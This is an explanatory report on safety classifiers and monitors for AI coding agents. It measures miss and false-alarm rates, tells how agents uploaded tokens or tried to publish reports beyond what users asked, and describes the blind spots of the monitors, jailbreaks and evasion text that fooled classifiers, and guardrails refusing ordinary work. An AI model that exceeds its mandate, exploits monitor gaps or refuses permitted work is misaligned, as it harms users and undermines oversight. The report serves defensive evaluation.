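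Moonshot had a reason to accept a partial result, because it published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, in November. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can leave out every external guardrail, and Moonshot can't monitor accounts either because it doesn't see those users' prompts. Removing the ability still has some effect there, although someone with enough data and computing power could train the model on the missing material.

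Screening has a greater advantage over filtering when a company keeps its model on its own servers, because the company can loosen a classifier for users it has verified, much as Anthropic did for its trusted partners with Mythos. Moonshot's filtering took the same skills away from everyone, including defenders who need to understand an attack to stop it.

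## Telling data theft from ordinary data transfer

Exfiltration, or moving data out of its owner's control without permission, doesn't require malware, because the ordinary commands for copying files work just as well. Suppose a small company has a script that contains this line:

```
rsync -a invoices/ files.example.com:archive/
```

The line copies the folder `invoices` into a folder called `archive` on another computer. This is a backup if the company controls that computer, but theft if it belongs to an employee who is about to join a competitor, and the script is the same in both cases. The name "archive" isn't evidence either way, because whoever set up the server could have called the folder anything.

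This code is easy to understand, but a guardrail also has to decide whether the data may go to that server. That depends on who runs the server, what the folder contains and who agreed to the transfer. The answer can change while the script stays the same, for example if the company stops renting the server and a stranger takes over its address. It can also differ between folders, because a web host that suits product photographs may be the wrong place for invoices. Mistakes are also hard to reverse. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and deleting the copy doesn't help once someone has read it.

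Coding agents can make this mistake without an attacker. Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour includes a case in which an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. The agent was trying to be helpful but went further than the engineer intended. Anthropic designed the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode mainly for cases like this and for honest mistakes, such as an agent assuming a shared system is a test system.

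### How auto mode checks an action

In Anthropic's auto mode, introduced in March 2026, most actions never reach the classifier. File reads and searches skip it because they can't change anything. Edits inside the project folder also skip it, since the developer can review and undo them using the project's record of changes. Users can also approve particular commands in advance, but auto mode ignores any rule broad enough to let the agent run any code. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. The classifier would therefore check the command that copies the invoices.

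Auto mode's check has two stages. In the first, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch) gives a one-token answer, block or allow, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If the answer is allow, the action runs. Otherwise, the same model reviews the same material again and reasons through it before it decides whether to block the action. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse most of the first one's computation.

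Anthropic tells the classifier to judge an action by its real effect, not by the wording of the command. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates what the script does. It receives the script's contents because the agent wrote the file with a tool call. A script that was already in the project is harder to judge. Even if the agent has read it, the classifier doesn't receive the contents, so a command that runs the company's existing backup script might not show where the data is going.

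Anthropic's classifier doesn't see what the agent reads, as a defence against prompt injection. Anthropic also removes the agent's own messages, so that they can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Otherwise, an agent that had wrongly concluded that a server belongs to the user would pass on its mistake with a persuasive explanation. The classifier still needs the user's messages. When Anthropic showed it only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions than any other version, but it blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

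### Declaring which destinations to trust

The command and the conversation may not show who controls a server, so auto mode relies on a trust boundary, a description of the places that count as the user's own. By default, it includes only the repository the agent is working in. Users and companies can add their web domains, cloud storage, internal services and the organisation account that holds their code. The classifier treats sending data anywhere else as possible exfiltration.

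It then checks the action against more than twenty blocking rules, including one on sending internal data outside the boundary and another on sending data to a service the user never named. Next it looks for exceptions, such as saving work to the repository branch that the session is using. Finally, it checks whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic made this last step strict, so anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

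Under the default settings, the classifier would probably block an agent that tried on its own initiative to copy the invoices to files.example.com. Once the company adds that server to its boundary, the same command can go through. This is because someone who knows who controls the server has supplied that information, not because the classifier has become better at reading code. *Running Codex safely* describes a similar arrangement for OpenAI's own use of its coding agent, Codex, with a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

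A declared boundary can be out of date or too coarse. A company that trusts its whole GitHub account also trusts any public repositories in that account. An agent could push private code to one of those, where anyone can read it, without crossing the boundary.

### How often the classifier errs

Anthropic measured auto mode's false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts, many of them obfuscated, which included web requests carrying sensitive data and code pushed to untrusted repositories. It also measured misses on 52 real overeager actions, in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous beyond the user's instructions. The last column of the table is derived from the two before it.

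| Test | Error measured | After first stage | After both stages | Flags the second stage withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% | 95% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | Attempts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Actions missed | 6.6% | 17% | 11% |

The second stage checks only what the first one flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch what the first missed. It withdrew 95% of the mistaken flags and 4% of the correct flags on exfiltration attempts. That means about 810 fewer mistaken blocks per 10,000 harmless actions, but 39 more successful thefts per 1,000 exfiltration attempts. This tradeoff is good for ordinary work, where attempts are rare, but worse for an agent that handles medical records.

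The 17% miss rate is the most worrying figure and also the least certain. It represents nine actions out of 52, and with a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample is small because Anthropic could include only dangerous actions that Claude attempted in real sessions and that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. It leaves out any that nobody noticed.

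In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a pull request, a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

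Consent to share data is often vague. Someone who asks an agent to share a script with a colleague has agreed to some kind of transfer, but probably not to publishing the script on a public website. In one case from Anthropic's log, an agent prepared to post a script on a code-sharing service to share it for debugging. Auto mode is meant to block this because the user may consider the script confidential. The synthetic attempts may have been easier for the classifier because probably few of them involved a user who had agreed to some kind of transfer.

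### What changed when auto mode became the default

At launch, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was much safer than letting an agent run unchecked, but arguably worse than a person who reviewed every action carefully. Its later evidence suggests that few people review actions that carefully. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. By June, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some shell commands in advance.

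Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request on screen with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped only 6 that auto mode would have allowed. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

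These people had nothing of their own at stake, so developers protecting their own customers' data might be more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, because the same fatigue would affect anyone who answers dozens of requests a day. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the comparison is less informative about transfers like the invoice backup, where a developer may know who owns the server but the classifier may not have that information.

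A second comparison, based on real sessions, is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose which mode to work in, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest tasks. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, quotes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who keeps manual approval for work on live systems. Such choices would raise the rate of serious harm in manual sessions even if both kinds of review were equally good.

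Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks, some of them attempts at data theft, into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving its classifier more context, including whether a repository is public and what state it is in. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the updated classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Most of this improvement apparently came from facts that the commands did not contain.

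To fill the gap in the trust boundary, the classifier now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the agent pushes code. This lets it treat a push to the team's private repository as routine and flag the same push to a public one. Separate rules specify where secrets and confidential information may each go.

Anthropic now also intends the classifier never to approve the clearest cases of exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This prevents the classifier from treating a vague remark as permission, though it is somewhat inconvenient for people who do want to send data outside. It doesn't help if the classifier wrongly labels the destination as inside the boundary.

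Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and decided to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode refused and asked the user what to do. Both steps were attempts to deliver the same report, but only the second would have made it public.

It is harder to tell how often auto mode stops legitimate work. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May 2026 included a refusal, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without getting in the way, but the figure doesn't show how many refusals were correct. At the 0.4% false positive rate from Anthropic's first test, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken refusal. A mistaken refusal usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and looks for another approach.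 After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### A reviewer that sees more

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's safeguards for Codex, which normally works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. Network access is off by default, so Codex must ask before sending data out, and a separate agent reviews the request. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the reviewing agent refused 7 of the other 720.

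This reviewer receives much of what Anthropic withholds from its classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it sees the agent's visible messages and the output of relevant tool calls, and it can look up missing information without changing anything. If the agent found the invoice server's address in the company's own settings, the reviewer might see that. But it might also read a planted note that describes a stranger's server as the official backup. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that such systems offer no guarantees.

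In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests. It refused 99.3% of injected attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, and 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers. These figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's because each company built its own tests.

The only direct comparison comes from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of the gap was due to the models. With no reviewer, an average of 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. In this test, Auto-review stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, while auto mode's classifier had very few such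 attacks to stop. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

### Secrets left in code

Developers also expose data by accident, including passwords, access keys and similar credentials, which programmers call secrets. A program that connects to a database needs a password, and the quickest way to supply one is to type it into the code. If the developer then publishes the code, the password is published too. As with the invoices, the problem is where the data ends up. The password belongs in the protected settings of the server that uses it, because a stranger who finds it in a public repository can use it to get in.

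The oldest way to find secrets is to search for patterns. Many companies issue access keys in a fixed format, with a recognisable opening, a set length and sometimes a checksum (extra characters that confirm the rest are valid). A regular expression, a formula that describes a pattern of characters, can find these keys reliably. Passwords that people make up have no such format, and GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI* explains that regular expressions work poorly on them and produce many false alarms. A long string of random-looking characters may be a key, an identifier for a version of a file, or a sample value from a tutorial.

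*Secret Breach Prevention in Software Issue Reports* (2024) shows how poorly pattern matching can work for finding secrets in ordinary writing. Its dataset has 25,000 items from bug reports, only 437 of which contain real secrets. Regular expressions got an F1 score of 3.4 out of 100, about what a detector would get by flagging every item. A method that added a trained language model scored 63.5.

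GitHub now combines the two approaches. *GitHub adopts cheaper AI model to catch secrets developers leave in code* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how regular expressions first pick out anything that resembles a credential. ModernBERT, a small language model that GitHub trained for this task, then estimates how likely each candidate is to be a real secret. It uses the file name, the credential type, nearby variable names and the surrounding text. A random-looking string called `password` in a live settings file would probably score high, while the same string in a folder of test examples might not.

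The hardest part is teaching the model to ignore strings that match a secret's pattern but don't grant access to anything, which GitHub calls hard negatives. Writing a rule for each exception would risk hiding real secrets, so GitHub trained the model on both real secrets and false alarms, with people checking the labels. It added synthetic examples of difficult cases, such as public keys and checksums. It also kept near-duplicates from appearing in both the training and test data, which would have inflated the model's test results.

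Ozturkler and Fu reported in *GitHub's model for secret detection* (October 2026) that the new model had cut median scanning time by 86% and raised weighted acceptance by 11.5%. Weighted acceptance is apparently a measure of how often developers treat an alert as valid. Pogorelec adds that running the model costs over 98% less than running the large language model it replaced. The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret than the gains in speed and cost, because developers can only accept or reject alerts they receive, and the model raises no alert for a secret it misses.

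The speed of a check determines whether it can run before code is published. A check at that stage, which GitHub calls push protection, can stop a password from getting out. If the alert comes after publication, the developer has to replace a password that someone may already have copied. GitHub's *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026) announced a limited trial that uses the new model in push protection to find passwords with no recognisable format.

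Truffle Security searched an August 2025 snapshot of 224 million public repositories for credentials and tried each candidate on the service that had issued it (*GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them*, 2026). In July 2026, 543,699 still worked, and half of those had been public for more than two years. Push protection roughly halved the rate at which recognised types of credential reached public code, but 51.8% of the working ones were of types it didn't recognise. Truffle Security sells tools for finding secrets, so it benefits from alarming numbers. Its test is still unusually strong evidence, because a credential that logs in is real. No similar test can establish whether a server is authorised to receive invoices.

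Once a secret is found, someone has to replace it in every program that uses it. When GitHub scanned its own repositories several years ago, about 15,000 of them, it got more than 20,000 alerts and took nine months to clear them. Secrets also turn up outside the code, such as in the logs of automated jobs, which can record a password if a program prints it. GitHub began scanning these logs in November 2026, but only for secrets in the known formats of particular providers.

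Secrets also end up in prompts. A developer who pastes a settings file into a chatbot to ask about an error also sends any password in it. A guardrail on the provider's servers can detect the password only after it has left the developer's computer. The guardrail can then recommend changing the password, but a scanner on the developer's machine could replace it with a placeholder before the prompt is sent, which would rarely affect the answer. Coding agents make this risk easier to overlook because they open files themselves. Auto mode lets them read files without a check, on the grounds that reading changes nothing, but whatever they read still goes to the provider's model.

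## How classifiers score when tested on code

Tests of classifiers on code compare each decision with a label that a person or another model has assigned, because there is no simple way to verify whether a program is harmful. Truffle Security, by contrast, could check whether a leaked credential was real by logging in with it.

The labels mean different things in different tests. Insecure code contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit, such as unprotected passwords stored by a login page. Biased code treats people unfairly, such as a loan program that deducts points from women. Malicious code is designed to do harm. An off-topic prompt, such as a question about *Macbeth* put to a programming tutor, may be harmless but has nothing to do with the service that receives it. A classifier can do well on one of these labels and fail almost completely on another.

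### Insecure code and malware in the same test

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 classifiers and moderation services in eight fields, including code generation and cybersecurity. They reduced more than 150 published safety policies to over 1,000 rules, then had language models with weak safety training write requests that broke each rule. They also had each request rewritten as a harmless one on the same subject, which made the numbers of harmful and harmless items about equal and kept classifiers from succeeding just by reacting to the subject.

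In the prompt-only setting, the classifier received only the user's request. In the full-conversation setting, it also received the model's answer, much as an exchange classifier does. Each cell in the table gives recall and then the false positive rate, in percent. Llama Guard comes from Meta, Granite Guardian from IBM, Bedrock Guardrail from Amazon and Azure Content Safety from Microsoft. The labels 1B, 3B and 8B give a model's size in billions of parameters.

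| Classifier | Insecure code, prompt only | Insecure code, full conversation | Malware, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 45.8 / 45.5 | 58.0 / 65.1 | 45.8 / 45.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.0 / 0.0 | 2.7 / 0.0 | 71.4 / 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 30.5 / 4.9 | 56.4 / 28.3 | 63.1 / 0.6 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 43.3 / 6.5 | 21.8 / 5.2 | 83.1 / 18.9 |
| Bedrock Guardrail | 31.3 / 27.5 | 71.1 / 60.0 | 73.8 / 6.9 |
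| Azure Content Safety | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.8 / 0.0 |

Llama Guard 3 1B did no better than chance on prompts about insecure code. It flagged nearly the same share of harmful and harmless prompts, so its recall was close to its false positive rate, as it would be if it flagged prompts at random. The 8B version raised no false alarms, but only because it flagged almost nothing. Llama Guard 4 did better than chance but missed more than two-thirds of the harmful prompts. Six of the 19 classifiers had a recall of zero on insecure code in both settings.

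Most of the same classifiers did far better on malware. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 71.4% of the malware prompts, compared with 6% of the prompts for insecure code. The purpose of a malware request is usually clear, while a request for insecure code may describe an ordinary program with one safeguard left out. Developers of moderation services also probably had violence, fraud and hacking in mind rather than insecure login pages, which may explain some of the low scores.

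Often the request doesn't mention the flaw in the resulting code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested whether leading models write secure programs, and security experts reviewed 120 failed attempts. Kimi-K3 tended to implement everything in the specification but leave out defences that weren't in it. When a check is missing, a text classifier has no words to recognise. Claude Fable 5 lost some of its attempts because Anthropic's safeguards rejected them, even though the benchmark tests secure programming.

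Biased code was much easier to detect than insecure code, probably because a request for biased code tends to name the group it would treat unfairly. WildGuard, a classifier from the Allen Institute for AI, caught 88% of the biased items and about 13% of the insecure ones, averaged over the two settings. Kang and colleagues also report a combined recall of 50.3% for code, which is far from both rates.

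### What a balanced test can hide

The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, can also mislead here. When half the items are harmful, a classifier that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

No classifier in either setting reached the F1 score on insecure code that flagging everything would get. The highest score was 0.62, from Bedrock Guardrail, which flagged 60% of the harmless conversations. A guardrail that flags everything is useless, but F1 on a balanced test penalises false alarms too lightly to show this.

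It also affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that larger classifiers are not always better. Kang and colleagues based this partly on average F1 across the fields, which was 0.485 for Llama Guard 3 1B and only 0.423 for the 8B version. On code and malware, at least, the smaller model got its score by flagging about half of all examples.

Harmful items make up a far smaller share of real traffic than of a balanced test. Of the test prompts that Llama Guard 4 flagged as insecure code, 86% really were insecure. If only one prompt in 100 were insecure and the error rates stayed the same, that figure would fall to about 6%.

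### Whether seeing the answer helps

Kang and colleagues report that 12 of the 14 classifiers they compared had higher F1 scores on code when given full conversations. On insecure code, some of the gain came from flagging more code overall. Llama Guard 4's recall rose by 26 points, but its false positive rate rose by 23, so it became only slightly better at distinguishing insecure code from the rest.

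The benefit of seeing the answers was much clearer for requests about exploiting vulnerabilities. Granite Guardian 3B wrongly flagged 70.4% of the harmless prompts but 0.5% of the harmless conversations, and its recall rose from 91.5% to 98%. A question about an exploit could lead to an explanation or to a working attack, and the answer shows which. With insecure code, the answer is a program, and the classifier still has to find the flaw in it. WildGuard's false alarms on vulnerability requests rose instead, from 34.7% to 52.3%, when it saw the answers.

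The team also tested deliberate evasion by adding text designed to mislead the classifiers to items that five of the strongest had all flagged correctly. The classifiers then let through between 62% and 100% of the items about insecure code. Each rate is a multiple of 1/13, so the sample may have contained as few as 13 items. That is enough to show that the classifiers were fragile, but too few to rank them.

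Models wrote all the requests in this test, and the labels come from the rules behind those requests, not from anyone running or reviewing the code. The results are from 2025, and classifiers have changed since then.

### Newer classifiers

*HazardAuditor* (2026) describes a classifier for agents that operate a computer. Its developers tested it on 6,400 requests in several languages, half of them unsafe. It caught 96.54% of the requests for malicious code and 95.14% of those for dangerous operations, but only 42.95% of those that would abuse computing resources. Across all categories, it wrongly rejected 108 of the 3,200 safe requests, or 3.4%.

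This result is better than any classifier achieved on malware prompts in the 2025 test, but the prompts were different, and the false positive rate covers all categories together. It also doesn't measure performance on insecure code, so classifiers may have improved on malware without solving that harder problem.

An older classifier's score also depends heavily on what it has to detect. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 8B on two sets of violations by agents. On a curated set, the classifier flagged 85% of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless actions. On AgentDojo, which simulates office work with planted instructions, it flagged only 54% of the injections, with a false positive rate of 10%. The paper attributes the drop to the classifier's training on harmful content, which only partly prepares it to detect breaches of an agent's rules.

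A scanner's false alarm rate means little without its miss rate, and vice versa. Tests on "skill" files, which add instructions and abilities to a coding agent, show why. *SkillGate* (2026) compared several scanners on 1,500 harmless skill files. ClawVet flagged 50.4% of them, while the SkillGate scanner flagged 1.13%. A version of SkillScanner that used a language model flagged only 0.73%, but at that setting it found only 18% of the malicious files.

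### When the harmful part is an address

In November 2024 a ChatGPT user asked for a program to buy cryptocurrency on a popular trading platform. The program sent the user's private wallet key to a web address that posed as a service for that platform. Within 30 minutes of running it, the user had lost about $2,500. The request was harmless, but ChatGPT had repeated an address that criminals had spread through documentation on sites programmers trust.

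*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models write programs that contain malicious web addresses. The team took 28,570 working pages from two lists of known scam sites and had language models turn the text of each page into programming tasks that a developer might plausibly request. Four models, in some cases the same ones that had written the tasks, then wrote the programs. The team counted a program as malicious if any of three detection services flagged a web address in it, and on average 4.24% of the programs met that test.

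Three members of the team checked that developers might ask for such things. The team then selected 1,377 prompts that had led all four models to write malicious code. On these prompts, seven models from 2025 produced malicious programs between 12.9% and 47.3% of the time. These rates don't apply to ordinary programming, because the team chose prompts that cause failures. About a quarter of the prompts also named a scam site, which few developers would do unless someone had already misled them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, largely because it refused 40% of the prompts. Of the programs it completed, 22.3% were malicious, close to GPT-5's 24.7%.

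Chen and colleagues ran an Nvidia classifier, Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2, on the prompts and the programs. It correctly blocked none of the prompts, which asked for ordinary software, but it detected at most 0.7% of any model's malicious programs. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of the 3,452 malicious outputs, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.43%.

Classifiers that read only text would struggle to do better. As with the invoice backup, the code doesn't show who controls the server it contacts, and a scam address may differ from a real company's by only a few letters. A classifier might have learned some scam addresses in training, but criminals can register new ones afterward.

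Sometimes the code itself shows that something is wrong. The program in the 2024 case sent a private key to an outside service, which is a serious mistake whoever runs the service. A classifier that had learned how wallets work could have flagged this without recognising the address. A program that only displays prices from a fraudulent site contains much less evidence of a problem.

The team recommends checking every address in a generated program against detection services before the user receives the code. This check would have made no errors in the team's own test, because the same services supplied the labels. In practice, its accuracy depends on how complete the services' lists are. The models produced some scam addresses that weren't in the databases the team started from, and the maintainers of one database have since added 62 of them.

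Letting a model look for the missing information helped less. When GPT-4o had web search and was told to check every address, the share of its programs that were malicious fell from 50% to 29.4%. Search results may be unreliable here because criminals had placed false documentation on trusted sites.

### A classifier for programming classes

Classifiers can score much higher on a narrower task. In *CodeGuard*, Raihan, Erdachew and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 8,000 prompts for university programming courses, of which 3,000 are irrelevant, 3,000 are relevant and safe, and 2,000 are relevant but unsafe. Two instructors helped define these classes, and the team used the academic-integrity rules of 18 courses to divide the unsafe prompts into 20 types.

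"Unsafe" here includes requests for ransomware and for complete homework answers. Asking a model to repair code breaks the rules when the code is for a graded project, but it is normal work for a professional. The label depends on the course, so a classifier trained on these prompts would raise many false alarms in a software company.

The team trained a 125-million-parameter model, PromptShield, on 6,000 of the prompts. It had an F1 score of 0.93 on a separate set of 1,000 that people had checked. The next best were Claude 3.7 at 0.64, GPT-4o at 0.62 and Llama Guard at 0.60. Training took 37 minutes on one graphics processor, so a university could easily afford to train its own version.

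PromptShield was trained on thousands of prompts from the same sources as the test, while the general language models received a description of the classes and one example of each. The comparison therefore shows the value of training for a particular setting, not that the small model is better at interpreting programs.

How Raihan and colleagues collected the prompts may also have made the classes easier to separate. The irrelevant prompts came from general collections, after the team removed any prompts that contained programming terms. The safe prompts came from programming exercises, and two language models wrote all the unsafe ones. A classifier could partly rely on these differences in vocabulary and style instead of the content of each request. Real students don't write in three separate styles, and the team had not yet tried the system in a classroom.

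### Monitors for the strongest coding models

Companies publish less about the monitors they use on their own models. Cybersecurity experts labelled the examples by hand in the difficult test where OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex monitor raised many false alarms, and they compared their judgements to keep the labels consistent.

OpenAI also paid people to look for the monitor's mistakes. In 2,151 hours they submitted 279 reports of prompts or answers that they thought it should have blocked. OpenAI counted a report only if two expert labellers agreed, and 132 qualified. Some of the other 147 may have been errors, but their number suggests that people who know the policy well can often disagree about what it covers. The policy changed over time, so these results apply to an earlier version.

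Another group spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, techniques that work on a whole set of forbidden requests. They found six that worked on all six test requests and 14 partial ones. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI concluded that the monitor still needed strengthening but that its other safeguards made the release acceptable.

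For the later GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI says its safeguards aim to make malicious use at scale harder while still allowing everyday security work. A monitor with that aim can let some individual requests through and still succeed if it makes a sustained attack impractical, which recall on single prompts doesn't measure.

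Kramár and colleagues found that changing how Google DeepMind's Gemini probes combined their scores largely solved the probes' trouble with long prompts, but that performing well on other unfamiliar inputs also required more varied training data.

### Risky operations given as code and as prose

RedCode, an early test of coding agents published by Guo, Liu and colleagues in 2024, found that agents refused risky operations more often when given them as code than when given descriptions in ordinary language. Its section on running risky code has 4,050 cases, according to Young and Moody's review.

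One possible reason is that code can be more explicit. A command that deletes a system folder specifies the folder and the action, while a description such as "free up some space" leaves the agent to work out the details. The agents were also more willing to run code with technical flaws than code that did something risky to the operating system. This resembles the gap between insecure code and malware in the 2025 classifier test.

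RMCBench, also from 2024, found the opposite. Its models refused requests described in words far more often than requests that supplied code. But RedCode asked agents to run code, while RMCBench asked models to write or complete it, and a model that has to finish a program may treat the request as an ordinary editing task. Both tests measured the models' own refusals, not separate classifiers, and the models are now old. Still, the results show that a harmful request in code is not always more likely to get past a model than one in words.

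### Where the errors come from

Some errors occur because the training data contains too little relevant code. RoBERTa, the small language model behind PromptShield, had an F1 score of 0.23 on the classroom test before training and 0.93 afterwards. Part of that gain may come from differences in style between the classes, but training on relevant examples clearly helps. Developers can fix this kind of error by collecting more examples if they can describe what a harmful one looks like, which is easier for ransomware than for a program that lacks a check.

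Long inputs cause errors that most of these tests would miss. PromptShield reads only the first 128 tokens of a prompt, which is enough for a typical homework question but not for a pasted file. If the harmful part comes later, the classifier never receives it. Developers can reduce such errors, as Kramár and colleagues did, but a high score on short requests is not evidence that they have.

More training won't reliably help a classifier when the deciding fact isn't in the text. The scam addresses are the clearest example. Similarly, Anthropic's auto mode made fewer errors once its classifier was given information from outside the code about whether a repository was public. A larger classifier might guess more accurately who owns a server, but a guardrail with access to a current record could look it up.

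Disputed labels limit what any of these tests can measure. When people checked 1,000 of the classroom prompts, they changed 26 labels, 23 of them from unsafe to safe. The sample had 250 prompts labelled unsafe, so about 9% of those labels were wrong. Nobody checked the training prompts in the same way, so PromptShield probably learned from similar mistakes.

Judges can disagree even on the simpler question of what a prompt asks for. In Young and Moody's first panel, the two models specialised in programming classed more prompts as requests for code, on average, than the three general models did. OpenAI acknowledges that experts may disagree about borderline cases even when they share a policy and have trained together. If experts would dispute 5% of the labels in a test, a two-point difference between two classifiers' scores may show only which one agrees more often with the people who wrote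 the labels.

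## False alarms and what they cost developers

Harmful actions are rare in ordinary programming, so even an accurate guardrail can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. In Anthropic's tests, the auto mode classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 5.7% of exfiltration attempts. If coding agents attempted a million actions and 100 were harmful, a classifier with those error rates would catch about 94 of the harmful actions and block about 4,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

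The figure of 100 is invented. The two error rates come from Anthropic employees' sessions and from synthetic attacks, so they may not hold for other users or other kinds of harm. The result depends heavily on how common harmful actions are.

| Harmful actions per million (assumed) | Caught | Harmless actions blocked | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 4,000 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 94 | 4,000 | 2% |
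| 1,000 | 943 | 3,996 | 19% |
| 10,000 | 9,430 | 3,960 | 70% |

Catching more attacks would hardly raise the share of alarms that are correct. Even if all 100 harmful actions were caught, about 2% of alarms would be correct. For half to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, less than a fortieth of the rate Anthropic measured.

A guardrail can be worth having even if most of the actions it blocks are harmless. In this example, it blocks about 42 harmless actions for every attack it catches. If each mistake takes up five minutes of a developer's time, stopping one theft takes about three and a half hours, which most companies would gladly accept. If each mistake ends a long session or suspends an account, the harm to developers is much greater.

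If 0.4% of checks produce a false block and the errors are independent, a developer has about a 55% chance (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰) of at least one false block in a session of 200 checks. Real errors probably cluster, because a project that triggers one false block is likely to trigger more, so a few developers can find the tool unusable even when the average rate is low. For example, if all the false blocks fell in one session out of ten, the overall rate would still be 0.4%, but developers in those sessions would face an average of eight false blocks each and everyone else would see none.

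### What developers reported in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with new cybersecurity guardrails. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises reporting by The Register, counts more than 30 complaints that month in Claude Code's public list of issues. Users said the guardrails blocked ordinary software development, prompts in Russian and material for cybersecurity courses. The count doesn't give a false positive rate, because nobody knows how many requests went through or how many blocked users never complained.

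In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, security practitioner Helton (2026) describes one of that month's blocks. Helton had asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a developer does something such as recording a change. Anyone who maintains a repository might ask this, but an attacker could also be interested in commands that run automatically.

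Users have also reported false alarms on work with no apparent link to security. In February 2026 a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported that OpenAI's checks kept flagging requests to restart the user's own programs and inspect a local database. The agent was using GPT-5.3-Codex, and the error message included a suggestion to try a less sensitive prompt. When Fable 5 came out in June, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* collected similar bug reports, including one about a refusal to help edit the CV of an application security architect.

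Mike Loukides, who writes for the technology publisher O'Reilly, lost a session with Claude to a false alarm. He had used Claude daily for a couple of months to read roughly a dozen technology news sites and summarise the day's articles. Then the guardrails on Claude Sonnet 5 flagged the task. After that, every prompt in the original session returned the same error message, and he couldn't use it to save a corrected version of the instructions to GitHub.

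When Loukides asked Claude why the task had been blocked, Claude attributed the block to a description of one news site that mentioned vulnerabilities and exploits. Loukides reworded the description, and the task ran in a new session. The successful run is weak evidence for Claude's explanation, because both the wording and the session had changed. A language model can also only guess why text was blocked, because it has no record of how a separate classifier scored it. A classifier that scores whole conversations may have responded to something other than particular words, though several users have concluded from cases like this that such words trigger the guardrails.

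These accounts show what kinds of work guardrails have interrupted. But they come from the people who were blocked and usually leave out the full conversation, so an outsider can't check whether each block was a mistake.

### Rates that someone has counted

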